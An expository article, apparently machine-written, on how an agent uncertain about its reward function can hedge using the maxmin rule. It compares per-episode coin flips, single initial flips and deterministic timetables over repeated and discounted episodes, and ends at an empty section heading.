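# Randomising against an uncertain reward function when an agent acts many times

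## Choosing between actions when the reward function is uncertain

A reward function assigns a number to each action that an agent can take in each situation, and the agent's task is to collect the largest total it can. Much of the theory of sequential decision-making, including reinforcement learning, assumes that somebody has already written down the reward function, which is often the hard part. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it very difficult to turn their preferences into exact numbers, that they would have to do so for every combination of situation and action, and that they may confuse how good a situation is in itself with how useful it is for reaching better ones. An agent may therefore have to act while several reward functions remain possible.

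An agent that is unsure which of several candidate reward functions is correct has the option of randomising. If it flips a coin between an action that scores well under one candidate and an action that scores well under another, it is not certain to score badly under either. Whether this still helps when the agent acts many times depends first on what randomising achieves in a single choice.

A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as a map from everything the agent has observed so far (the states visited and the actions taken) to a probability distribution over its next action. A policy is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on one action, and randomised otherwise. An episode is one complete run of a task, after which the task starts again. Each candidate reward function is called a reward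 hypothesis, and any of them may be correct.

### Ambiguity and the maxmin rule

An agent faces risk if it can attach a probability to each reward hypothesis, and ambiguity if it has no probabilities that it could defend. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight. Daniel Ellsberg asked in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) whether it affects how people behave.

His best-known test uses two urns. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B explains this preference, because anyone who thinks red has less than an even chance there must think black has more than an even chance, and should prefer to bet on black from urn B.

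Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which became a journal article in 1989, explain the pattern by dropping the assumption of a single prior (a prior being the probability distribution that a person holds before seeing evidence). Someone with too little information to settle on one prior may regard a whole set C of priors as possible. If that person dislikes ambiguity, each option f is worth its expected utility under the least favourable prior in the set:

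J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is the person's utility function. The person then picks the option with the highest J. This rule is maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices fit the rule, for some utility function and some closed convex set of priors, exactly when the choices satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of these are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory, but two matter for randomisation. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. Certainty independence requires that mixing the same sure payoff into two options never reverse the preference between them. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, which rules out a preference for hedging, where one uncertain option does well when another does badly.

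When an agent's reward function is uncertain, the unknown fact is which reward hypothesis is right, and the options are policies. Grand-Clément studies the version without priors, in which the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected return under the reward function that is worst for that policy. This is the same rule with a set C that contains every distribution over the hypotheses, because a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst case. We can imagine that an opponent, nature, picks the reward hypothesis that is worst for the agent.

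### Two actions and two hypotheses

Grand-Clément gives about the smallest example in which the maxmin policy is randomised. It has one state and two actions, a1 and a2. Under hypothesis r1, a1 earns 1 and a2 earns 0, and under r2 the rewards are reversed. The possible policies compare as follows in a single episode where the agent acts once.

| Policy | Expected reward under r1 | Expected reward under r2 | Worst case |
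|---|---|---|---|
| a1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin between a1 and a2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a1 with probability x | x | 1 − x | min{x, 1 − x} |

The fair coin is a hedge because it guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 under every hypothesis. No policy can guarantee more. The two expected rewards, x and 1 − x, always add up to 1, so the smaller of them is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when x is 1/2.

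The split is even because the rewards are symmetric. If a2 earned 3 under r2 and the other rewards stayed the same, the expected rewards would be x and 3(1 − x), which are equal at x = 3/4, and the guaranteed value would be 3/4. The agent would play a2 only a quarter of the time, because a 1/4 chance of earning 3 has the same expected reward as a 3/4 chance of earning 1. Multiplying all the rewards by 3 doesn't change the best policy when there is a single known reward function, but the relative scale matters when there are several hypotheses. An agent that applies maxmin therefore has to assume that a unit of reward under r1 is worth as much as a unit under r2.

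The fair coin can still have an advantage when the agent rules out extreme priors. If r1 has probability q and the agent plays a1 with probability x, the expected value is qx + (1 − q)(1 − x). When the agent considers every q from 1/4 to 3/4, either action alone has a worst case of 1/4, while the fair coin yields 1/2 because q cancels out when x is 1/2. The coin loses its advantage only when all the priors favour the same reward function. For example, if q runs from 0.6 to 0.9, a1 alone guarantees 0.6, which is more than the coin's 1/2.

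A Bayesian, who holds one prior, gains nothing from the coin. With even odds, a1, a2 and every mixture of them are worth 1/2. With any other odds, the Bayesian strictly prefers one of the two actions, and randomising is worth less than taking that action. The maxmin agent and the Bayesian with even odds both value the coin at 1/2, but the Bayesian also values each action on its own at 1/2, while the maxmin agent values each at 0.

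Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to maxmin, which they think leads to overly conservative policies. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the two-action example, this is also the fair coin, whose largest expected regret is 1/2, compared with 1 for either action alone.

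### Raiffa's coin and the order of moves

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made the coin argument in 1961, in a published comment on Ellsberg's paper. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, sets it out for the urns. A person facing the unknown urn flips a fair coin, betting on red if it shows heads and black if it shows tails. The bet wins with probability 1/2 whichever colour the ball is. The known urn offers the same chance, so the person has no reason to pay extra for it. Replacing the two ball colours with r1 and r2 gives the two-action example.

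Raiffa meant the argument as a criticism of ambiguity aversion, but a defender of maxmin can accept it and conclude that an ambiguity-averse agent ought to randomise whenever it can. This hedge is available only to an agent that is free to take either action. Saito notes that Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour of the bet in advance, so the subject had nothing to randomise between.

It also requires nature to choose before the coin lands, or at least without knowing how it landed. Suppose that nature moves afterwards and can see the result. If the coin selects a1, nature picks r2 and the agent earns 0. If the coin selects a2, nature picks r1 and the agent earns 0 again. With V(a, r) for the reward of action a under hypothesis r, the two orders of play differ in where the minimum stands:

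- Nature chooses before the coin lands: min over r of [½ V(a1, r) + ½ V(a2, r)] = 1/2
- Nature chooses after seeing the coin: ½ min over r of V(a1, r) + ½ min over r of V(a2, r) = 0

The minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima. The value of the hedge is the difference between the two, which is 1/2 in this example.

Which calculation applies is partly a matter of judgement, because nature is usually an imaginary opponent. If the right reward function is already settled and the coin can't affect it, the calculation with nature moving first seems correct. If a real adversary sees the coin's result before acting, the value is 0 whatever the agent believes. Saito regards both ways of evaluating the coin as legitimate, and suggests that calculating from the coin's result makes more sense to someone who thinks of the ball's colour as determined after the toss. In Saito's model,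 a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far a person believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. For an agent that considers every prior, the coin in the two-action example is worth δ × 1/2 + (1 − δ) × 0, or δ/2. Raiffa implicitly assumes that δ is 1.

### Before and after the flip

Suppose δ is 1 and nature has already chosen. Before the coin flip, the agent expects a reward of 1/2 under either r1 or r2. If the coin selects a1, the agent will receive 1 if r1 is right and 0 if r2 is right. Its worst case is then 0, the same as if it had picked a1 without a coin.

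The standard complaint against a one-off coin flip is partly about outcomes. Whichever hypothesis is right, the agent gets nothing half of the time, so the guaranteed 1/2 is an expected reward that no single episode delivers. The coin replaces certain failure under one hypothesis with an even chance of failure under each. Someone who judges policies by their expected reward under each hypothesis should count this as an improvement, but it may not reassure someone who has to live with the result of one episode. Grand-Clément remarks that using a random number generator for part of a decision can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare. The complaint is also about the agent's own reasoning, since a maxmin agent that reconsiders after the flip may want to flip again.

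People respond to both descriptions of the coin. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) ran a laboratory version of the urn problem. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Each subject made a single bet, on white, green or yellow. Some groups could also let a third party choose between green and yellow by tossing a coin after the draw. This coin bet is always better than a bet on white, because it wins with probability 50 per cent whichever colour is drawn from the unknown urn, while white wins with probability 49 per cent.

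With only the basic instructions, 26 per cent of the subjects who had the coin option took it, and 37 per cent bet on white. A second group first watched a short video that showed the coin's chances of winning for each ball colour, as seen before the flip. In that group, 67 per cent took the coin. A third group watched a matching video that went through heads and tails in turn, as seen after the flip, and explained that neither leaves a known chance of winning. In that group, 41 per cent took the coin. Among subjects who watched both videos, 55 per cent took the coin and 23 per cent bet on white. The groups had only 44 to 56 members each, so the percentages are rough. But the bets were the same in every group, and Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many subjects had not fully understood them from the basic instructions.

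The result differed when the experimenters offered no coin bet and subjects could only imagine a toss and then place the bet themselves. After both videos, 58 per cent of these subjects bet on white, compared with 45 per cent after the basic instructions alone. That rise could be due to chance, but the gap between 58 per cent here and 23 per cent where the coin bet was available is unlikely to be. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that some people want a randomising device because they do not trust themselves to follow the result of an imagined toss.

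Repetition seems to resolve the complaint about outcomes. If the agent flips a fresh coin in each of many episodes, good and bad results should offset one another under either hypothesis, so the agent's average reward may be 1/2 even though no single episode yields 1/2. It remains to be checked whether repetition turns a guarantee about expected reward into one about reward received, and whether the agent still needs the coin once it can divide its episodes between a1 and a2.

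## Many episodes under one fixed reward function

Suppose the agent faces the two-action choice T times and the same reward hypothesis is right in every episode. The agent does not know which hypothesis is right, and it cannot observe its rewards along the way (a single reward would reveal the answer). If it plays a1 in N of the episodes, it earns N under r1 and T − N under r2. These totals add up to T whatever the agent does, so no policy can guarantee an expected total of more than T/2.

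### Three ways to reach T/2

With a single initial flip, the agent flips a fair coin before the first episode and plays the selected action in all T episodes. With per-episode flips, it flips a fair coin before each episode. It can also follow a fixed schedule without randomising, the simplest of which is to alternate between a1 and a2. For even T, all three schemes give an expected total of T/2 under both r1 and r2, so the maxmin rule ranks them equally. For odd T, alternation plays one action one time fewer than the other and guarantees only (T − 1)/2, which is 0 when T = 1.

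The totals the agent actually receives differ greatly. Each pair in the table gives the total under r1, followed by the total under r2.

| Scheme | Totals for T = 100 | Totals for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single initial flip | (100, 0) or (0, 100) | (10,000, 0) or (0, 10,000) |
| Per-episode flips | about 50 each, standard deviation 5 | about 5,000 each, standard deviation 50 |
| Strict alternation | exactly (50, 50) | exactly (5,000, 5,000) |

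The figures for per-episode flips come from the binomial distribution. The flips are independent, so each adds 1/4 to the variance of N. The variance is therefore T/4 and the standard deviation is √T/2. With 100 episodes, N falls between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. With 10,000 episodes, it falls between 4,900 and 5,100 about as often.

The average reward per episode has a standard deviation of 1/(2√T), which is 0.05 for 100 episodes and 0.005 for 10,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average differs from 1/2 by at least ε is at most 1/(4Tε²). For any fixed ε > 0, this bound goes to 0 as T grows, which is the law of large numbers for this case. Over a long series, an agent that flips a coin in each episode therefore earns nearly the same average as an agent that could play half of a1 and half of a2 every time. *Randomized Strategies* (LaValle, 2020) describes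 the same effect in zero-sum games: over endless repetition, a randomised strategy's average cost becomes its expected cost, although a player may still regret the result of an individual trial.

The law of large numbers concerns the average reward per episode. The total's typical distance from T/2 grows with the square root of T, from 5 at 100 episodes to 50 at 10,000. Someone who needs a total of at least 5,000 from 10,000 episodes has only about an even chance of getting it with per-episode flips, but is certain to get it by strictly alternating.

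Flipping once at the start gains nothing from repetition, because the law of large numbers requires many independent or nearly independent flips. The average reward is 1 or 0 however long the series lasts, so the objection to a one-off coin flip applies to the whole series, with T times as much at stake.

### What averaging leaves

Flipping a coin in each episode averages out the coin's randomness but not the agent's uncertainty about the reward function, because the same reward function applies in every episode. With a fair coin, this uncertainty doesn't affect the expected reward, which is the same under both hypotheses. If the agent instead plays a1 with probability 0.6, its average reward approaches 0.6 under r1 and 0.4 under r2. After 10,000 episodes, it can be almost sure that its total reward is either about 6,000 or about 4,000, but it knows no more than it did at the start about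 which. Further episodes would not bring the two limits closer together.

An agent that plays a1 in all ten thousand episodes is at the other extreme. It flips no coin, so all the uncertainty about its total reward comes from not knowing which reward function is correct, and it is betting every episode on r1.

Even when hedging makes the two totals equal, the agent earns less than it would if it knew the right hypothesis. Over T episodes it earns about T/2 instead of T, so it loses about 50 units of reward in 100 episodes and about 5,000 in 10,000. Repetition makes the agent's result predictable but doesn't reduce the loss per episode.

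An agent that can divide its episodes between the actions can therefore reach T/2 with a timetable, which avoids the coin's noise. The same holds for uneven splits. In the variant where a2 earns 3 under r2, the maxmin policy plays a1 with probability 3/4. Over 100 episodes, a timetable that plays a1 in three of every four episodes earns exactly 75 under r1 (75 episodes worth 1 each) and exactly 75 under r2 (25 episodes worth 3 each). A coin with the same odds has a mean of 75 under both hypotheses, but its standard deviation is 4.3 under r1 and 13 under r2, because each episode of a2 counts for three times as much under r2.

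A fixed schedule is also easier to explain than random choice. It works here because the reward function cannot change between episodes, so a predictable schedule does no harm.

### State-action frequencies

Most tasks have many states, and an action affects which states come next. The comparison carries over because the expected return depends on the policy only through how often the agent takes each action in each state. Grand-Clément proves this for discounted rewards. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward received t steps after the start counts γ^t times its face value. The state-action frequency of state s and action a is the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to take a in s:

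μ(s, a) = sum over t of γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The expected return is a sum over steps. Grouping the steps by state and action turns it into

R(π, r) = sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) × r(s, a)

where π is the policy and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. For a given policy, the frequencies are the same under every reward hypothesis, because the reward function has no influence on where the agent goes. And for a given reward function, the return is linear in the frequencies.

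Not every table of numbers is a possible table of frequencies. The discounted time that the agent spends in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states:

sum over a of μ(s', a) = p0(s') + γ × sum over s and a of P(s, a, s') × μ(s, a)

Here p0(s') is the probability of starting in s', and P(s, a, s') is the probability of moving to s' after taking a in s. The non-negative tables that satisfy these equations form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in more dimensions. Its corners are the frequencies of stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A policy is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state.

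It follows that the agent loses nothing by considering only stationary policies. Suppose a policy, which may depend on the past in any way, has frequencies μ. Consider the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, b) over all actions b. (In states that the agent never reaches, any choice will do.) This policy has the same frequencies as the original, so it has the same expected return under every possible reward function, and therefore the same worst case. A maxmin optimal stationary policy exists if the set of possible reward functions is compact, as any finite set is.

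The best stationary policy may have to randomise. With a single known reward function, the return is linear on the polytope, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, where the policy is deterministic. The worst case over several reward functions is the minimum of several linear functions. Its graph looks like a roof made of flat panels, and the highest point may lie on a ridge away from the corners of the polytope, where the policy randomises.

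For K reward hypotheses r1, …, rK, the agent can find the optimal policy by solving a linear program:

maximise v
subject to v ≤ sum over s and a of μ(s, a) × ri(s, a), for i = 1, …, K
and μ in the polytope

Each extra hypothesis adds one constraint, and standard software solves such problems quickly. Uncertainty about how actions move the agent between states is much harder to handle, because the return is not linear in the transition probabilities.

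Grand-Clément's example with one state and two actions is an endless series of discounted choices. In its program, the flow equation requires μ(a1) + μ(a2) = 1/(1 − γ), and the hypotheses require v ≤ μ(a1) and v ≤ μ(a2). The solution sets both frequencies to half of 1/(1 − γ), so the stationary policy plays each action with probability 1/2. If γ is 0.9, the discounted weights of all the episodes add up to 10 and the guarantee v is 5.

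The solution can depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the reward function depends on an unknown number u between 0 and 1, and only the first step counts. In state s0, action a1 earns 1 − u and a2 earns −1. In state s1, a1 earns 0 and a2 earns 2u − 1. An agent that is certain to start in s1 should play a1 there, because a2 might earn −1. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it should play a1 in s0 and randomise evenly in s1. This guarantees an expected reward of 1/4, while playing a1 in both states guarantees 0. As u rises, a2 in s1 earns more and a1 in s0 earns less, so the gains from one offset the losses from the other.

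For a series of T episodes without discounting, it is simpler to record a separate probability for each step. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) sets out this finite-horizon version, in which d_t(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The policy may depend on the step number, so a timetable is an ordinary deterministic policy. With two episodes, the linear program for the two-action example has a line of solutions. The agent can play a1 with any probability x in the first episode and 1 − x in the second, and the worst-case expected total is 1 for every x. The fair coin (x = 1/2) and strict alternation (x = 1) are both solutions. The program contains only expected totals, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

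### One draw or many

Game theorists distinguish two ways of randomising over a sequence of choices. In a mixed strategy, the player randomly picks one complete plan at the start. In a behaviour strategy, the player randomises afresh at each decision, with probabilities that can depend on what has happened so far. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in any finite game, a player with perfect recall can replace any strategy of one kind with a strategy of the other kind that gives every outcome the same probability. Perfect recall means that the player remembers all their own past moves and everything they have learned.

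A single initial flip and per-episode flips produce different distributions over action sequences, and Kuhn's theorem does not make them equivalent. Over two episodes, the single initial flip produces a1 a1 and a2 a2 with probability 1/2 each, while per-episode flips produce all four sequences with probability 1/4 each. To reproduce the single initial flip step by step, the agent has to flip a fair coin in the first episode and then repeat that episode's action. To reproduce per-episode flips over T episodes with one draw, it has to draw uniformly from the 2^T possible action sequences.

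The two schemes do have the same state-action frequencies. This equivalence is weaker than Kuhn's, because equal frequencies guarantee the same expected totals under every hypothesis but not the same spread. That is enough for an agent that considers only expected totals, but one that cares about the spread has to consider the whole distribution over sequences.

Perfect recall also matters in practice. An agent that starts each episode with no memory of the previous one can't act on a single initial coin flip unless someone has recorded the result, and it can't alternate unless it knows the episode number. Flipping a coin in every episode requires neither memory nor the episode number, which is an advantage even when alternating would give a steadier total reward.

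### Time-sharing

Researchers have studied timetables of this kind in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent minimises one long-run average cost while keeping others below fixed limits. The maxmin problem with finitely many hypotheses has nearly the same form, since the agent looks for the largest v such that its average reward is at least v under every hypothesis. Such a constraint can make a randomised policy necessary for the same reason that several hypotheses can.

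Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, distinguish a policy's expected frequencies from its realised ones, which are the fractions of time the agent spends on each state and action in a single run. They had shown in earlier work that deterministic policies that change over time can achieve every table of long-run frequencies that any policy can achieve, given finitely many states and actions and some regularity conditions. An agent with a long-run average criterion can therefore always use one of these deterministic policies instead of randomising.

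Their 1991 paper also relies on a standard result that extends the law of large numbers from coin flips to tasks with states. Under a stationary policy, the realised frequencies converge to the expected ones with probability 1, provided that the agent always ends up in the same set of states and keeps returning to each of them. Without this condition, repeated flips may not average out. Suppose that the first action leads into one of two rooms that the agent can never leave, and that only a1 is available in one room and only a2 in the other. Even if the agent flips a coin at every opportunity, the first flip determines all its later actions. This stationary, randomised policy therefore produces the same totals as a single initial flip. In a series of episodes, the restart after each episode prevents this.

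When the environment has states, it also matters when the agent switches policies. Altman and Shwartz (1993), in *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, propose policies that alternate between several stationary deterministic policies and switch only on reaching a predetermined state. The stretch between two visits to that state is then a complete cycle of one policy, much like an episode. Cycles of different policies can take different amounts of time. If one policy takes 2 steps per cycle and the other takes 8, an agent that alternates after every cycle spends 80 per cent of its time on the second policy. To divide its time evenly, it must run four cycles of the first policy for each cycle of the second.

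Altman and Shwartz value time-sharing mainly for its flexibility. Long-run averages depend only on the limiting frequencies, so an agent that is still estimating some feature of its environment can change its timetable as it learns and still reach the optimal average. This also makes the long-run average a very lenient criterion. An agent that chose a1 for the first 1,000 episodes and alternated from then on would have a long-run average of 1/2 under both hypotheses, but if the series stopped after episode 1,000, its total reward under r2 would be 0.

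### When later episodes count for less

Discounting makes timetables harder to construct because the episodes no longer have equal weight. If episode t, counting from 0, has weight γ^t, the total weight is 1/(1 − γ). Per-episode coin flips give an expected discounted total of 1/(2(1 − γ)) under either hypothesis. Strict alternation starting with a1 gives 1/(1 − γ²) under r1 but only γ/(1 − γ²) under r2, because a1 is played first in each pair of episodes. A timetable matches the coin flips in the worst case only if it divides the episodes into two groups of equal total weight.

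Such a timetable exists if and only if γ is at least 1/2. The first episode has weight 1, and all later episodes together have weight γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 when γ is below 1/2. In that case, the action the agent plays first has more than half of the total weight, even if the agent never plays it again. The best timetable then plays one action in the first episode and the other in every later one, which guarantees γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.4, this is 0.667, compared with 0.833 for the coin.

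For γ of at least 1/2, the theory of repeated games provides a method of construction. In *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) asked whether players who could reach a combination of average payoffs using a publicly visible coin could also reach it without one. The arithmetic is the same for the uncertain agent, with a payoff for each reward hypothesis instead of one for each player. Their answer uses a lemma that they credit to Sylvain Sorin. If there are m pure options and the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/m, a deterministic sequence can exactly reproduce the discounted payoffs of any mixture. For two actions, the bound is 1/2.

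In each episode, the agent plays the action furthest below its target share of the total weight. For γ = 0.6 and a target of one half each, the first six episodes have 40, 24, 14.4, 8.6, 5.2 and 3.1 per cent of the total weight. The agent starts with a1, which leaves a1 short by 10 percentage points and a2 by 50. It then plays a2 three times, until a2 is short by only 3 points, and then a1 twice. After these six episodes, a1 has 48.3 per cent of the total weight, a2 has 47.0 per cent, and the remaining episodes have 4.7 per cent.

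The construction works because neither action ever overshoots its target. Before episode t, the two shortfalls add up to the remaining weight, which is a fraction γ^t of the total, so the larger shortfall is at least half of the remaining weight. The next episode uses a fraction 1 − γ of that weight, which is at most half when γ is at least 1/2, so it fits within the shortfall of the action that is further behind. Both shortfalls therefore stay at or above zero, and since their sum tends to zero, each of them does too. With m actions, the largest shortfall is at least 1/m of the remaining weight, so the same argument works whenever γ is at least 1 − 1/m. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) states the bound in this inclusive form. At γ = 1/2 with two actions, the timetable is a1 once and then a2 in every later episode, because the first episode has the same weight as all the later ones combined (1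 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …).

The table compares the guaranteed discounted totals over an endless series.

| γ | Per-episode flips (expected) | Strict alternation | Best timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.476 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.938 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.737 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 49.749 | 50 |

When γ is close to 1, even strict alternation does nearly as well as the coin. As γ approaches 0, only the first episode counts, so the best timetable's guarantee falls to 0 and the coin's to 1/2, their values in a single episode. Fudenberg and Maskin likewise note that when the discount factor is near zero, the payoff of any sequence is roughly the payoff of its first action.

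The threshold also follows from work by Soichi Kakeya, who asked in 1914 which numbers can be made by adding some of the terms of a convergent series. For positive terms in decreasing order, he proved that the possible sums fill a whole interval exactly when no term is larger than the sum of all the terms after it, as *On a new condition implying that an achievement set is a Cantorval* (2025) recounts. For the weights 1, γ, γ², …, this condition holds exactly when γ ≥ 1/2. *Subsum Sets* (Nitecki, 2011) shows that for the powers of 1/3, the possible sums form a Cantor set, which is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. The first gap is in the middle, so an even split is among the first splits to become impossible.

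Below the threshold, a timetable can still produce some uneven splits. With γ = 1/3, strict alternation starting with a1 gives a1 exactly 3/4 of the total weight. This is the maxmin share in the variant where a2 earns 3 under r2, so the timetable earns 9/8 under both hypotheses, as much as the best coin. An impatient agent therefore has to compare its target share with the shares that timetables can produce at its discount factor to find out whether it needs a coin.

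Similar limits arise in fair division. In *Patience ensures fairness*, Brandl and Mackenzie (2023) study whether people who value time slots differently can share them fairly by taking turns, without money or randomisation. For each number of people, they find a level of patience that is enough to ensure a proportional allocation, in which each person receives at least an equal share by their own valuation. Dividing an agent's episodes among reward hypotheses is a similar problem, except that the hypotheses all share one discount factor.

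Discounting also prevents the noise of per-episode flips from averaging out completely, even over an endless series, because the early flips keep a large weight. The share of the total weight that goes to a1 has a standard deviation of ½√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)), the same as for (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) episodes of equal weight. That is only 19 episodes for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.9, the discounted total has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.15.

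Below the threshold, the agent can get the same expected total as flipping a coin every episode, with much less variation, by flipping once to decide which action goes first. With γ = 0.4, it plays the selected action in the first episode and the other action from then on. Under each hypothesis, its discounted total is then either 1 or 0.667, with an expected value of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Flipping every episode gives a standard deviation of 0.55.

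## Whether the hedge is for one episode or for the whole series

An agent that alternates between a1 and a2 for 100 episodes earns a total of exactly 50 whichever reward hypothesis is right, but in every episode it takes an action that earns 0 under one of the hypotheses. Alternating therefore counts as a hedge if we take the worst case over the whole series, but not if we take it separately in each episode.

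### Where the minimum stands

A randomised plan for many episodes involves an average over coin flips and a sum over episodes, and the minimum over hypotheses can stand outside or inside either of them. Let a_t be the action in episode t, and let E be the expectation over the coin flips. Three quantities then compete for the name "worst case":

- Worst case of the expected total: min over r of E[sum over t of V(a_t, r)]
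- Expected worst total: E[min over r of sum over t of V(a_t, r)]
- Sum of per-episode worst cases: E[sum over t of min over r of V(a_t, r)]

The worst case of the expected total is the maxmin value used so far, which is T/2 for all three schemes when T is even. For the expected worst total, nature sees every flip and then picks one hypothesis for the whole series. For the sum of per-episode worst cases, nature picks again in every episode, after seeing that episode's action. Each extra freedom can lower the value but never raise it.

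If the agent plays a1 in N of T episodes, the lower of its two possible totals is min{N, T − N}, or T/2 − |N − T/2|. With 100 fair flips, N differs from 50 by 3.98 on average, so the expected lower total is about 46.0. The expected shortfall from T/2 grows roughly as 0.4√T, which makes it about 40 in 10,000 episodes. Per episode, the expected lower total rises from 0 when T = 1 to 0.460 when T = 100 and 0.496 when T = 10,000. Flipping a coin in every episode therefore hedges the realised total almost completely when the series is long. If the agent flips only once, at the start, and repeats the chosen action, the lower total is 0 however long the series is.

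A fourth quantity, sum over t of min over r of E[V(a_t, r)], takes the minimum inside the sum but outside the average over flips. The worst-case hypothesis can differ from episode to episode, but it can't depend on how the coins land. Both kinds of coin give 50 on this measure. Strict alternation gives 0, because each episode's action is fixed in advance and is therefore evaluated under its worst hypothesis.

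| Scheme, T = 100 | Worst case of expected total | Expected worst total | Per-episode worst cases, before any flip | Per-episode worst cases, after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single initial flip | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Per-episode flips | 50 | 46.0 | 50 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternation with a random start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent flips one coin to choose its first action and then alternates. Before the flip, each action is equally likely in every episode, and the total is 50 however the coin lands. No scheme improves on 0 in the last column, because each action earns nothing under one of the hypotheses.

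### Utility of expected returns, of returns or of rewards

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning face the same choice. Their agents receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and a utility function u turns the vector into a single number. An uncertain reward function fits this format if each hypothesis is treated as an objective and u returns the smallest number in the vector. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) describe the reverse translation, in which one imagines that only one objective is the true one and the agent does not know which.

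*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places to apply u. Let R_t be the reward vector at step t, and let G be the return of one episode, the discounted sum of its reward vectors.

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): E[sum over t of γ^t u(R_t)]

If u is a weighted sum, the best policy is the same under SER, ESR and RSR. If u is the minimum, rewards are undiscounted and G covers all T choices, then SER, ESR and RSR are the first three quantities defined above. If each choice is instead its own episode, ESR is 0 for every scheme, as RSR is. The ESR value of a long series therefore depends on how the series is divided into episodes.

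When the utility function is the minimum, ESR is never higher than SER, but with some other utility functions it can be. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries for someone whose utility is the sum of the squares of two rewards. The first pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second pays (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. SER is higher for the first lottery, at 18 against 12.02. ESR is higher for the second, at 19.4 against 19, because squaring gives extra weight to the rare payment of 10.

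In the two-action example, SER gives all the schemes the same value and ESR gives them all 0. The criteria lead to different choices once there is a compromise action. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which one action yields a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, while another always yields (1, 1). They multiply the two objectives, but taking the minimum produces the same ranking. Using the minimum, and with one reward per episode, the compromise is worth 1 under both criteria. The gamble is worth 1.5 under SER but 0 under ESR, because one objective gets nothing in every episode.

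The length of the series matters if the payments add up for the same person. An agent that takes the gamble in all T episodes has an expected worst total of 3 × E[min{N, T − N}], where N is the number of times it receives (3, 0). After five episodes this is 4.69, less than the 5 from the compromise. After six it is 6.19, compared with 6 from the compromise, and after 100 it is 138, compared with 100. An agent that can choose between (3, 0) and (0, 3) directly does even better by alternating, which gets 150 on each objective in 100 episodes. Under RSR, though, alternating scores 0 and the compromise scores 100.

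Roijers and colleagues consider SER appropriate when the policy will run many times and the returns accumulate across episodes, for example because the same user runs it each time. They consider ESR more appropriate when the policy will run only a few times, or when returns do not accumulate because each episode serves a different user. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) illustrates SER with a commuter, who may accept a rare slow journey in return for a faster average, and ESR with a patient, who cares only about their own treatment.

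How somebody judges the results can matter as much as the number of users. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a power plant that must keep its yearly emissions below a limit should use SER, because clean days offset dirty ones. If the city instead fines the plant for each day above a daily limit, it should use ESR.

The rule needs a qualification for agents that randomise. SER gives a single flip at the start of the series the same value as a new flip in each episode, but the single flip does not average out, however many times the same user runs the policy. An agent that uses SER for a long series must therefore also flip again in each episode.

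An agent that maximises ESR can also gain from keeping a running total of its reward under each hypothesis, because the best action in a state can depend on past rewards. Roijers and colleagues describe a state where the agent can take (4, 4) or (0, 5), and u is the minimum of the two totals. If it arrives with (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with a minimum of 7. If it arrives with (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with a minimum of 5, because (4, 4) would leave it with 4.

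### An experiment with work schedules

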